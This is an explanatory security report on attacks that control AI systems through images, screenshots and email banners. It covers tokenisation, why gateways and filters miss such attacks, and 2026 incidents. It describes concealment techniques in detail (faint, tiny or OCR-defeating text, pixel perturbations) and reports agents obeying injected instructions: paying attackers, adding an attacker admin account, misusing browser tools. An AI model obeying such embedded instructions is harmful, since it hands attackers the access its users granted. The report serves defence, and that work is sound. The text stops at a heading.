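# Attacks on AI systems through images, embedded media and screenshots

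## How AI systems read images, and how this can be exploited

An image attack is an attempt to control or deceive an AI system through an image it reads, such as a photograph, a scanned page, an email attachment or a screenshot of a web page. The targets are multimodal models, which take images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. Businesses use these models to process invoices, sort mail and operate websites, so a picture from a stranger can reach software with access to money and private files.

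Suppose a company uses one such model to read the shared inbox and draft replies. The model also checks receipts for employees' expense claims, approves small claims, and browses the web to compare prices and order supplies. Because it approves claims and places orders, it is an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as clicking, sending or running code as well as answering. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and plans toward a goal, so one bad picture early in a task can affect every later step.

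An attacker doesn't need a password for any of this. Anyone can email the company or put up a web page that the model may visit, and a dishonest employee can submit a receipt.

### From file to tokens

An employee scans a receipt on an A4 page at 130 dots per inch, which gives a file of 1075 by 1520 pixels. Software first decodes the compressed JPEG or PNG into a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. The next step is preprocessing, which covers anything software does to an image before the model receives it, such as resizing, cropping or compressing.

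Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, works through a page of exactly this size. Claude handles an image as a grid of patches, each 28 by 28 pixels. On the standard tier of models, an image may have at most 1,568 pixels on each side and 1,568 patches in total. The receipt is within the pixel limit but needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, so the software shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels and adds a thin blank strip at the bottom to reach a multiple of 28. The model receives 33 columns by 47 rows, or 1,551 patches.

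Other models treat the same file differently. Claude's high-resolution tier allows 4,784 patches, so the scan goes through at full size. OpenAI's image documentation describes patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a limit of 2,500 for GPT-6 Astra at the "high" detail setting; the receipt needs 1,632 and keeps its size there too. A security team should take from this that the person who opens the original file may not be looking at the picture the model received. (Attackers can use that difference to hide text.)

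The model does not receive the file's metadata, such as the date and the type of camera. Anthropic's *Vision* guide states that Claude receives none of it, and OpenAI likewise says its models do not process metadata or original file names. This protects the company from commands typed into a photo's metadata fields, unless other software extracts them and passes them to the model as text. But it also means the model does not receive details that might expose a fake receipt.

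Next, the multimodal model's vision encoder turns the pixels into the numbers that the language model works on. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes the usual design. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of numbers (768 for a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels) and converts the list into a vector with a learned linear map. A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies language models, then updates each patch's vector with information from the others. For example, the vector for a patch that holds half a digit can reflect the other half in the neighbouring patch.

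The language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each turned into a vector of a fixed length. A small additional network, the projector, converts the image vectors to fit. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patch vectors, averages neighbouring ones down to 256, and projects those to the length of the language model's vectors. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a slightly different step, in which a two-layer network compresses each square of four patch vectors into one visual token.

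After that the picture has no separate channel of its own. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, explains that the patch vectors simply join the language model's input as any word's vector would. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the typical order of the whole sequence:

X = [X_system, X_image, X_question]

In the company's case, X_system is the standing instruction to check claims against the expense policy, X_image is the 1,551 patches of the receipt or the visual tokens made from them, and X_question is the question of whether the claim is valid. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything in X plus the answer so far.

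Some designs keep images more separate from text by feeding them in at each layer of the language model instead of placing them in the sequence. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compares the approaches and finds that image vectors placed in the sequence move steadily closer to the text vectors as they pass through the layers, while those fed in layer by layer stay separate throughout. This makes it more plausible that a model could lose track of what came from an image, though it does not prove it.

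### Why words in a picture can act as commands

An attacker could add a line of small print to the bottom of the receipt, stating that the finance department has already approved the claim and that the checker should mark it valid. The model has to read that line because its task is to read receipts. Nothing in the conversion from pixels to tokens reliably marks the line as content to inspect, not an instruction to follow.

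This is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model has to process, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker writes into the model's prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides the instructions in outside content such as a web page. The receipt is an indirect case. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to the models themselves, which "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". A database can enforce that boundary if the programmer uses parameterised queries, which guarantee that it will never run a customer's name as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far,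 and David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

Chat software wraps every message in tags that record whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool, and the developer's code can identify which part was an image. But the model learns to respect these tags in training, and it can fail to do so. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this on text. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which tag surrounds a passage, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers couldn't rely on wording. Then they applied the classifiers to a conversation that included the model's own reasoning. Style outweighed the tags, as the reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the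 entire conversation in user tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attack success rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Words in a picture plausibly gain authority from their style in the same way, but these experiments did not involve pictures.

Developers try to train models to make this distinction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives images "No Authority" by default: a model should ignore instructions inside them unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. The document also states that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it. The rule is therefore a training target, and the company in the example should not treat it as an access control.

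*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 21 pairs of instructions that no single answer could satisfy, such as replying "HELLO" and replying "GOODBYE". When a model received only one instruction, it complied almost every time, whether the instruction was typed or in an image. When one instruction was typed and the other was in an image, the models followed the typed one more often, by a factor of about 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 for Kimi-K2.6.

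That is reassuring, but less than it seems, because the small print on the receipt offers an answer to the employee's question rather than contradicting it. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave models images of documents that contained injected commands. Plain, readable text in the images was enough to get two recent models to make the tool call the attacker wanted: Gemini 3.1 Pro in 55.4% of cases and Grok 4.3 in 64.3%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never made the call.

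The advantage of typed text over text in images may also shrink. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training in which models receive instructions as text and images as things to describe. They found that further training on harmless instructions written in images weakens it. Because people do photograph questions and expect answers, *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) trains models to keep to the developer's rules whether a request is typed or shown in an image. The training data has equal shares of typed requests and requests drawn as images, and no example appears in both forms. But training a model to accept requests from images could make it less reluctant to follow other instructions in them, so buyers can't assume that a newer model is safer in this respect.

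### Four things an attacker can do

Instructions in a picture are only one of the options. The others need different access and do different damage.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an image | Words in any picture or page the model reads | Control of the model, along with the access it holds |
| Pixel changes that mislead the model | Exact pixel values, and usually a similar model to compute them on | A correct reading of the image |
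| A misleading screen | What the agent's browser or desktop displays | The intended action: a click lands on the wrong thing |
| A forged image as proof | A file that the company accepts as evidence | Money or approval, although the model read the file correctly |

Visual prompt injection is prompt injection that reaches the model through an image or a rendered screen. In the company's inbox, a banner in a supplier's email could contain an instruction to forward recent invoices. The attacker needs no technical skill beyond typing words into a picture. The damage depends on what the assistant can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. An assistant that can only draft replies can do much less damage than one that can send them.

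An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, computed to make a model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output. A person looking at an altered hotel bill sees an ordinary bill, but the model may describe something else. Computing the change is easiest in a white-box attack, where the attacker has the model's internal parameters. Against a commercial model, the attacker normally has only black-box access, without the parameters, and relies on transfer, where an attack made on one model also works on another. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The attacker picks a target picture, adjusts the original until a freely available vision encoder produces similar vectors for both, and then sends the result to the closed model. The paper reports that recent methods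 of this type succeed more than 90% of the time at making closed systems such as ChatGPT-4o describe the target picture.

The main weakness of pixel attacks has been that they give an attacker only loose control. A perturbation that escapes notice can make a model describe a different picture, but making the model follow an exact command is much harder. Visible text can specify any command, but a person may notice it. Ding and colleagues try to get both precise control and concealment by adding a very faint text overlay to the image and then computing a perturbation that strengthens the text's meaning. The overlay alone had little effect unless the user asked the model about text in the image. Their attack belongs to both of the first two rows of the table, and a defender who checks only for readable words or only for odd pixels could miss part of it.

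Misleading screens are a risk for agents that operate software. A computer-use agent sees only screenshots and acts by screen coordinates. A browser-use agent sees screenshots together with a list of the page's interactive elements. According to Anthropic's guide, when a developer asks Claude where to click, Claude answers with a pixel position in the screenshot. Those coordinates don't show which program drew the button or what it does. A web page could display a convincing imitation of a company's own approval dialog over a button that does something else. Because the page then contains no instruction to the model, a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not detect the attack. Screens can also carry visual prompt injection, so after an incident it is worth establishing whether the agent followed written instructions or misjudged what it was clicking.

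A forged image can cost a company money even when the model reads it correctly. For example, a model may accurately report the 480 euros shown on a receipt for a payment nobody made. Such forgeries are easy to make because image models, including OpenAI's, will edit an existing picture from a written request. Anthropic warns that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated and tells developers not to rely on it to detect fakes. Resisting injected instructions would not help a model catch the forged receipt. The company would have to check the claim against something outside the picture, such as a card statement.

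### What counts as success

Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. They define that goal very differently, so ranking the attacks by these rates would be a mistake. In the document test by Zhang and colleagues, an attack succeeds once the model issues a call to the attacker's chosen function, even if the details are wrong, such as a transfer to the wrong account. In a separate test of an agent that summarises a web page, Ye and colleagues count a success only when the agent has uploaded the secret file to a remote server. The 90% figure for pixel attacks concerns image descriptions and involves no action.

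The attacker's effort matters as much as the goal. Zhang and colleagues allow their black-box attacker unlimited queries to the agent. This is realistic for someone who can buy access to the same model and practise, but it overstates what a stranger sending one email could do. Seven fixed attack templates, delivered as images, never succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in the document test. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises using knowledge of the defence, reached a 17.8% success rate.

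### How the attacks developed

The first attacks altered pixels. In 2013 and 2014 researchers found that small computed changes to an image could make classifiers, which only assign labels, give wrong answers for no visible reason. In 2021 Goh and colleagues reported a cruder attack on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Attaching a written label to an object could make CLIP identify the object as what was written on the label. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) traces later attacks with readable text to that observation. By 2023 chat models accepted pictures, and researchers altered images and audio clips so that a model would follow instructions encoded in them. Another group called images optimised to steer a model while it runs "image hijacks". Zhang and colleagues review more recent attacks, which take over web agents that navigate by screenshot.

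Image attacks have become more serious because they can now make an agent take an action, such as placing an order, where earlier they made a classifier return a wrong label. Defences have lagged behind these attacks. *Walking the Embedding Space* points out that the filters organisations use against prompt injection check the text of a request but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

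## Where images enter, and what email, endpoint and content controls inspect

A filter that doesn't inspect pixels is a problem only where a model reads images that outsiders can influence. The company in the example therefore needs to list those places before it buys anything. For each one, it should record who controls the image, what software changes it before it reaches the model, which model reads it, and what that model can do next.

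### An inventory of image inputs

| Input | Who controls the image | What software changes it | Which model reads it | What the model may then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner or logo in an email | Any sender, or whoever runs the server that hosts the picture | The mail system fetches and scales it | Inbox assistant | Draft a reply, search earlier mail |
| PDF or Word attachment | Any sender | A converter turns the pages into images | Inbox assistant | Draft a reply, search earlier mail |
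| Photo or scan of a receipt | The employee, and whoever issued the receipt | A phone app compresses it, then preprocessing shrinks it | Expense checker | Approve a small claim |
| Product photo in an online shop | The seller who uploaded it | The shop crops and recompresses it | Shopping agent | Choose a product, place an order |
| Screenshot of a web page | The site's owner, its advertisers and anyone who can post there | The browser draws the page, then preprocessing shrinks the screenshot | Shopping agent | Click, type, place an order |
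| Old email or receipt from the archive | Whoever sent it in the first place | Storage software may have compressed it already | Any of the three | Whatever the current task allows |

The column on who controls the image is easy to get wrong. "Supplier" is too narrow an entry for the email banner, because anyone who knows the recipient's address can send one. If the email only links to the picture, whoever runs the server hosting it can swap the picture after the security software has scanned the message. An instruction on a receipt could come from the employee who submits it or from the shop, since an honest employee would photograph a dishonest shop's receipt without a thought.

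Listing the software matters because the mail scanner gets the original picture, while the assistant may get a shrunken copy. Someone should be able to save the exact image the model received, or an investigation after an incident will start from the wrong picture.

In the example, one model fills all three roles, with a different set of instructions for each. The inventory should still give the model's exact version, because Zhang and colleagues found that some models follow injected text far more often than others. A provider's upgrade can therefore change the risk in an inventory row even if the company changes nothing.

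The final column shows which rows deserve attention first, but it is accurate only if the roles are separate. If the assistant can approve claims and place orders while it reads mail, the banner's row should list approvals and orders too. The archive has a row because assistants fetch material on their own. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack through an assistant's data sources may not need any direct input from the user.

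Staff chat and calendars would need their own rows if the company connected them. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that messages in Teams, its workplace chat program, typically bypass email gateways, and that mail systems process calendar invitations differently from ordinary attachments. The added risk from bypassing the gateway depends on how much protection the gateway gives.

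### What each control checks

Suppose an attacker emails the shared inbox two polite lines of text and a PNG banner. The banner contains an instruction, in small but legible print, to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. Suppose also that the assistant can send mail and the company owns every common security product.

The mail server checks the sender first. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sending machine against it. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature, which proves that the signing domain's owner vouched for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the "From" line, which the reader sees.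 The domain's owner can ask other servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail. These checks are good at stopping a stranger who pretends to write from a real supplier's domain, but they don't stop one who buys a domain and configures it properly.

On 1 June 2026 somebody used such a domain in a fraud campaign that, according to Microsoft, reached more than 67,000 users at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The messages came from a Slovak domain with DKIM set up, were sent through Amazon's bulk email service, and passed both SPF and DKIM. They contained no malicious link or attachment, only a request meant to be answered by email. The sender wrote to role addresses such as "payroll" and "accountsreceivable", the kind of shared inbox that the company in the example has handed to its assistant. Each message also contained an invisible one-pixel image that signalled when someone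 opened the email. An assistant that loads remote images would presumably send the same signal.

The next control is the secure email gateway, a filter that compares links with lists of known bad sites, may visit them itself, and checks attachments for forbidden file types and known malware. This works when the danger is behind a link or inside a file. Attackers already interfere with it by putting a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, in front of a fake sign-in page. Microsoft counted 11.9 million attacks of this type in March 2026. The banner doesn't need a CAPTCHA because it has no link for the gateway to visit.

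Addison (2026), in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, explains that most email security products look for signs that someone wants the recipient to click, open or believe something, but a message aimed at an AI assistant only has to arrive and look dull. Addison works for Darktrace, which sells a competing product, but the argument doesn't depend on test results.

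Many gateways pass unfamiliar attachments to a sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that opens each file and records what happens, such as a new program starting or a connection to an odd server. In the sandbox, an image viewer displays the banner and does nothing else. The sandbox doesn't contain the company's assistant, which is the only program that would react to the words.

Antivirus software compares files with the fingerprints and code patterns of known malware. Endpoint detection monitors laptops and servers for suspicious behaviour, such as a word processor launching a command shell. Both remain useful against malformed images that exploit bugs in the software that decodes them, but they find nothing in a well-formed PNG. When the assistant forwards the invoices, endpoint software on the company's machines records at most a mail program sending mail. If the assistant runs on a provider's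 servers, the company has no endpoint software there.

Content disarm and reconstruction is stricter because it treats every incoming document as dangerous. The software takes the document apart, removes macros, scripts and embedded files, and builds a fresh copy from the rest. It usually decodes and re-encodes pictures, which removes metadata and may disrupt an adversarial perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. But the rebuilt file has to look the same to the recipient, so the words in the banner survive.

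Some companies place image moderation in front of a model. The moderation service sorts pictures into categories such as sexual, violent or hateful, and a banner about invoices fits none of them.

Prompt filters are the only controls on this list that developers built to detect injection. A text-only filter checks a request for phrases typical of an attack. It would check the employee's request to summarise the day's mail, and perhaps the two polite lines, but not the banner, which reaches the model as pixels. The company could run OCR on the banner and pass the text to the filter, though OCR may miss words that the model can read.

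Text filtering is hard even when the text is plain. According to Addison, broad rules flag a lot of harmless mail and narrow rules miss attacks with different wording. Researchers at Google had a similar problem when they searched an archive of the public web for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

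Data loss prevention checks outgoing mail, uploads and other data leaving the company for card numbers, confidentiality labels or passages from protected documents. It doesn't examine the incoming instruction, but it might catch the data the assistant sends out as a result. That is doubtful in the example, because the accounts department sends invoices from the same account every day, and a rule strict enough to block the assistant would also block the department's own invoices.

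Web filters block pages by address, category and reputation. They keep the shopping agent away from known malicious sites, and they can prevent an upload to an unfamiliar server. But a hostile product photo in a large online marketplace can pass these filters because the marketplace's address has an excellent reputation.

### Why they all miss the banner

Most of these products search for something harmful in the sender, the file or the link. The banner is a valid PNG from a properly configured domain. It runs no code, contains no link and is harmless to a person who reads it. The harm begins when a model with access to the invoices treats the words as an instruction. The model then acts with permissions the company deliberately gave it, and the mail log shows an authorised account sending an ordinary email.

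Conventional tools can inspect more in some formats than in others. SVG images can contain scripts, and a PDF can show a person something different from what software reads. An ordinary photograph or screenshot has neither feature.

The standard catalogues of AI threats include images as a route of attack. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, placed prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications, and one of its scenarios is an instruction hidden in an image that accompanies harmless text. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, classifies instructions in multimedia from outside sources as indirect prompt injection. A vendor can claim to cover prompt injection as OWASP defines it and still inspect only text, so buyers should ask whether the product examines the pixels that the model will receive.

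### Image spam and the OCR response

Twenty years ago, as mail filters got better at detecting spam text, spammers moved their adverts for pills and penny stocks into images, which were still meant for people to read. Schneier (2007), in *Image Spam*, quoted "Computers can't see" as the explanation for why this worked.

Image spam grew very fast. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *The rise and rise of image-based spam*, dates the trick to January 2003 at the latest and cites figures from the security company IronPort showing that image spam rose from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 16% a year later. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) estimates the January 2007 peak at nearly 52%. Another security company, Marshal, measured a peak of only 40%, according to techpartner.news' *The end of image spam* (2007), so these numbers are rough.

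Early in 2006, developers announced OCR plug-ins for SpamAssassin, a popular open-source spam filter. According to Graham-Cumming, spammers then cut images into pieces that the mail program put back together, drew random lines through the words, and by August were sending animations in which a single frame held the message. They also scattered random pixels over each copy so that no two had the same fingerprint. The plug-in's developers countered some of these techniques, for example by merging the frames of an animation before reading them. But OCR was slow, and *The medium or the message* (2006) criticized common OCR filters for needing too much computation and being inaccurate.

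In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) measured how much OCR added to spam filtering. SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules and labels a message as spam if the total passes a threshold, normally five. The OCR plug-in contributed three points if it found a suspicious keyword in a picture, which was not enough on its own to label a message as spam. The researchers replaced the pictures in 1,779 real spam emails with one full of obvious spam words. They then distorted that picture step by step, in three ways, while keeping it readable for people.

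With clean text, the plug-in recognised every image. At the strongest distortion, it recognised none of the images altered by two of the methods and about 66% of those altered by the third. The whole filter, with its text classifier and internet checks switched on, still caught 75% to 90% of the messages. On the spammers' own images, it caught over 80% without OCR, and OCR raised this by only 6%.

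The rest of the spam filter could compensate because bulk spam leaves other evidence, such as blacklisted servers, familiar sales talk in the body and copies that other recipients have already reported. An attacker who writes once to one inbox from a new domain leaves much less. The company can reasonably expect its existing mail filter to catch some mass campaigns against AI assistants, but it should expect little help against a message written for it alone.

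Image spam then collapsed. Symantec put its share at 14.5% in June 2007, and SC Media's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down* gives 8% for July. Some spammers moved the same pictures into PDF files, and one such wave targeted more than 30 million people in ten days of June. PDF spam reached nearly 20% of all spam but fell below 1% by the end of August, according to eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*.

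Nobody established why. Symantec's Doug Bowers, interviewed for *Spammers Go Old School as Gimmicks Fail*, thought spammers "gave up" as filters improved, while Marshal's Bradley Anstis called better filtering only a possible reason. Better filters may have been enough because spammers could easily go back to text and links. Similarly, few attackers targeting AI assistants have a reason to use images while hidden text works, but a company that blocks hidden text well may give them one.

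### QR codes

A QR code is a link stored as an image. Microsoft says QR codes appeal to attackers because scanners that look for text don't find the address, and because the victim usually opens it on a phone that the employer doesn't manage. A single image can therefore get a link past both the email gateway and the office web filter.

Microsoft detected 7.6 million QR phishing attacks in January 2026 and 18.7 million in March, the highest monthly figure in at least a year, before the number fell to 17.4 million in April and 8.3 million in June. Most of the codes were inside documents, with PDFs carrying 79% of all codes in April and 58% in June, when Word files carried another 40%. To check a code in a document, a gateway has to open the file, extract or render its images, find and decode the QR code, and look up the address. Codes placed directly in the email body, which are easier to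 access, grew 336% in March to 5% of the total, then almost disappeared.

Scanners can't be credited with the whole decline. In early March, Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents phishing tools to criminals. Its sites were the destination for 20% of QR campaigns in March and 14% in June. If those shares also hold for individual messages, the service's decline explains about a quarter of the drop of 10.4 million. The rest could come from better filtering, changes in criminals' methods, or wider effects of the disruption, but Microsoft's figures don't show how much each contributed. Malicious calls through Teams kept rising over the same months, and by the end of June they were nearly ten times their mid-2025 level.

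*Dual-Module QR Codes* (2026), a paper the SANS Institute published in August, demonstrated that attackers can also bypass the QR scanners in corporate email gateways.

Even so, QR phishing is an easier problem than the banner, because a QR code decodes to an address that the gateway can look up, visit or block. The banner's text is an English sentence about invoices. There is no list of bad sentences to check it against, and the same sentence might be legitimate in a message from the finance director.

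### Where the existing controls do help

The case for the existing products is stronger than the banner example suggests. Vendors have responded to image attacks before and are doing so now. Microsoft added QR phishing defences to Defender for Office 365, its email filter. Darktrace scores emails by the density of prompt-like phrases in them, and adds weight for signs of concealment such as a white font. A gateway could also use a multimodal model to check every picture and flag any instructions in it, which 2006 hardware couldn't have done.

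That would be an improvement, but the checking model would also process the attacker's text, and attackers have already tried to exploit this. In December 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden instructions for the AI system that reviews advertisements. The page included repeated claims that a compliance team had already approved the content.

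Simple rules about which pictures to load can achieve more than clever detection. In the early 2000s spammers kept their images on remote servers. Graham-Cumming records that this form of image spam died out after mail programs began to block remote images by default. Spammers switched to attachments, but the rule had closed one route completely without having to assess any pictures. The company could stop the assistant from loading remote images, and give it attachments only from senders who pass DMARC and have written before. Sender authentication is much more useful for this kind of rule than for judging what a message contains. Attachments sent from a known supplier's hijacked account would still get through.

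Controls on outgoing data and web traffic are worth keeping because they can work even after the model has followed an attacker's instructions. A web filter that allows uploads only to a short list of approved sites would block an attack like the one Ye and colleagues tested, which depends on an upload to the attacker's server. It would not stop a false approval of an expense claim, because the approval never leaves the company's own systems.

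### Attacks seen in 2026

Criminals are now trying to give instructions to other people's AI systems. Almost all published cases involve hidden or visible text, and images play at most a small part in them.

The case most relevant to the company's email is a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a single message targeted both the employee and the employee's AI assistant. The employee received a password-protected attachment, which traditional email security has trouble inspecting. If the employee ignored it, hidden instructions could still make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. The message came from a public-sector domain and passed reputation-based filtering. Barracuda also described an invoice email containing hidden instructions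 for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a vendor's payment details.

Barracuda lists four common ways of hiding such instructions: HTML comments, text that the page's styling makes invisible, encoded data, and zero-width characters. Because all four are text, software can strip them out before the assistant reads the message, as Barracuda recommends, but this would leave a banner image unchanged. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was.

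On the web, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documented two campaigns in July. In one, a fake documentation page for programmers told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and gave them a way to pay. The instructions were in off-screen text and in metadata meant for search engines. In an isolated environment, Zscaler tested an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit on 26 models, and the agent paid when running on four of them. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but never the amount the page requested, so there is no sign that a real agent paid. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have set the price low to stay within companies' spending limits for agents.

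Zscaler's products now detect these pages by name, so a web filter can catch an injection once someone has found it. This detection covers known web pages, and a new image on a reputable site would need separate handling.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March, examines the scam advertisement in detail and describes the nearest thing to an image attack. The scammer made 24 separate injection attempts on one page, most of them with hidden or encoded text. One used a script to draw the words onto a canvas, an area of a web page that holds pixels, where OCR could find them but a text scan of the page would not. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker. The article opens with an instruction to AI agents not to run OCR on its images. Many of these are screenshots of malicious prompts, which a security team's assistant might well read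 while summarising the news.

Two broader counts suggest that the activity is growing from a low base. In April Google compared several snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were crude, and many seemed to be pranks or experiments. Addison reports that the number of Darktrace customers with signs of possible injection attempts has risen by 90% since late 2025, but concedes that Darktrace can't always tell what a given case was, and that prompt injection has only a handful of documented victims so far. One domain is on both Unit 42's and Zscaler's lists of malicious sites, so adding up the reports' cases would count some attackers twice.

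The absence of images from this record is limited evidence that image attacks are rare. Google's search covered the text of web pages, so it would have missed any instruction in an image, and it left out most social media, where people post many screenshots. Darktrace's score is based on the wording of emails. If someone had sent the banner to a thousand companies this year, these methods would probably have missed it.

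Whether an injection counts as text or image can also depend on the system that reads it. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the injections were plain visible text, for example in a page's footer, where few visitors look. An assistant that reads the page's code receives those words as text, but a computer-use agent receives them as pixels in a screenshot, so the same page becomes a visual prompt injection even though its author never made an image. If the company moved its shopping agent from page code to screenshots, off-screen and invisible text would no longer reach it, but the footer text still would, and a text-only filter could no longer check that text.

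## Checking for instructions hidden in images

The banner in the supplier's email gets past the mail filters even though anyone who looked at it could read the small print. An attacker who expects someone to look can make the words tiny or faint, make them appear only after software shrinks the picture, or replace them with symbols. Hiding an instruction usually makes it less reliable, because the model also has more trouble with text that people can't see. A defender needs to know how much each kind of hiding reduces the attack's reliability.

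### Legible text

Attackers often have no reason to hide their instructions, because nobody looks at most of the pictures an assistant handles. In March 2026, *Image-based Prompt Injection* measured how well visible text works. The researchers wrote 12 versions of an instruction to ignore the picture and output "XXX". They placed each version in neon purple letters in the middle of everyday photographs and sent these to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo five times each. An attempt succeeded if the model produced the attacker's text instead of describing the photo. The versions succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, and one of the two that reached 100% repeated its demand several times.

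This test made the attack about as easy as possible, because the researchers sent no question with the photographs and the only request the model received was the one in the picture. In the company's inbox, the model would also receive an employee's typed request to summarise the mail, and Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to favour typed instructions over conflicting ones in images.

Attackers don't always need to hide their instructions. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, describe tests that the browser maker Brave ran on AI browsers in 2025. One of these browsers, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a page that the user had only asked it to open. Those instructions were ordinary page text, but a filter that looks only for signs of hidden text would also miss instructions written legibly in a banner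 image.

### Small and faint text

*Image-based Prompt Injection* also measured what concealment costs. The researchers took the eight most successful versions of the instruction and shrank the purple letters. At a font-size setting of 0.30, the model followed 303 of 800 attempts. At 0.20 it followed 80, and at 0.10 none. (The earlier test had started at 1.0 and reduced only text that didn't fit.)

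Next, the researchers kept the letters large enough to read but made them blend into the photo. When each pixel of a letter was a slightly brighter copy of the pixel beneath it, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. When each letter had the average colour of the small patch behind it, the attack succeeded at most 25% of the time. Using a single colour for the whole text worked better. The researchers chose a smooth area such as a road surface, averaged its colour, and made the text 20 steps brighter on a scale of 0 to 255. This succeeded 41% of the time, and 64% when the text also named the objects in the photo and told the model to ignore them. With no added brightness, the same text succeeded 18% of the time.

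The 64% figure is the study's headline result for hidden text, but the paper reports no test with human viewers. The figure is therefore better evidence of how well GPT-4-turbo could read the text than of whether people would miss it. A difference of 20 steps on a smooth road surface may be easy to overlook at a glance but obvious to someone checking for it.

Chaikin and Sahib, researchers at Brave, showed in October 2025 that instructions hidden in faint text can work against a real product. Perplexity's Comet browser lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask its assistant about it. The researchers put pale blue text on a yellow background, where a user would hardly notice it. The browser extracted this text from the user's screenshot and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The text contained instructions for the assistant to misuse its browser tools.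 Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. The researchers suspected that Comet used OCR but couldn't confirm it, because the browser's code isn't public. If they were right, OCR read the faint text correctly, and the fault was in how Comet handled the result.

OCR failed in a more recent case. In July 2026 the security company DeepKeep announced an attack called InkJect, in which an AI coding assistant comes across a picture in a public code repository. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked the model to add a basic information page to a website. The instructions in the picture made the model also add a member login system with an administrator account for the attacker, and the developer saw no sign of the extra work.

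DeepKeep hid the text in two ways. One picture had white or nearly white letters on a white background, so it looked empty. The other had letters so skewed or distorted that OCR returned nothing useful, although the model could still read them. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) explains that OCR looks for characters with expected shapes, while a multimodal model interprets the picture more broadly and can recover the meaning despite poor contrast, noise or an odd perspective. Spammers distorted their adverts in 2006 for a similar reason, but people still had to be able to read them.

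According to Antipov, all four models tested (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5) followed the instructions in both versions, although they would have refused the same commands as ordinary text. Davison adds that success rates varied between models, but neither article gives the rates, and both rely on DeepKeep's account. InkJect is therefore good evidence that the attack can work on these models, but not that it works often.

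In 2025 *Nature Communications* published an oncology study of four models (GPT-4o, Reka Core, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus), according to Intelligibberish's *Images That Hijack AI* (2026). A successful prompt injection in medicine could be hard to notice, because if a model followed an instruction to report nothing unusual, its report would look like one for a normal scan. Hospitals also can't reject every image that has words in it, because scans often contain legitimate text, such as a patient's name or a date.

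### Text that appears when the image shrinks

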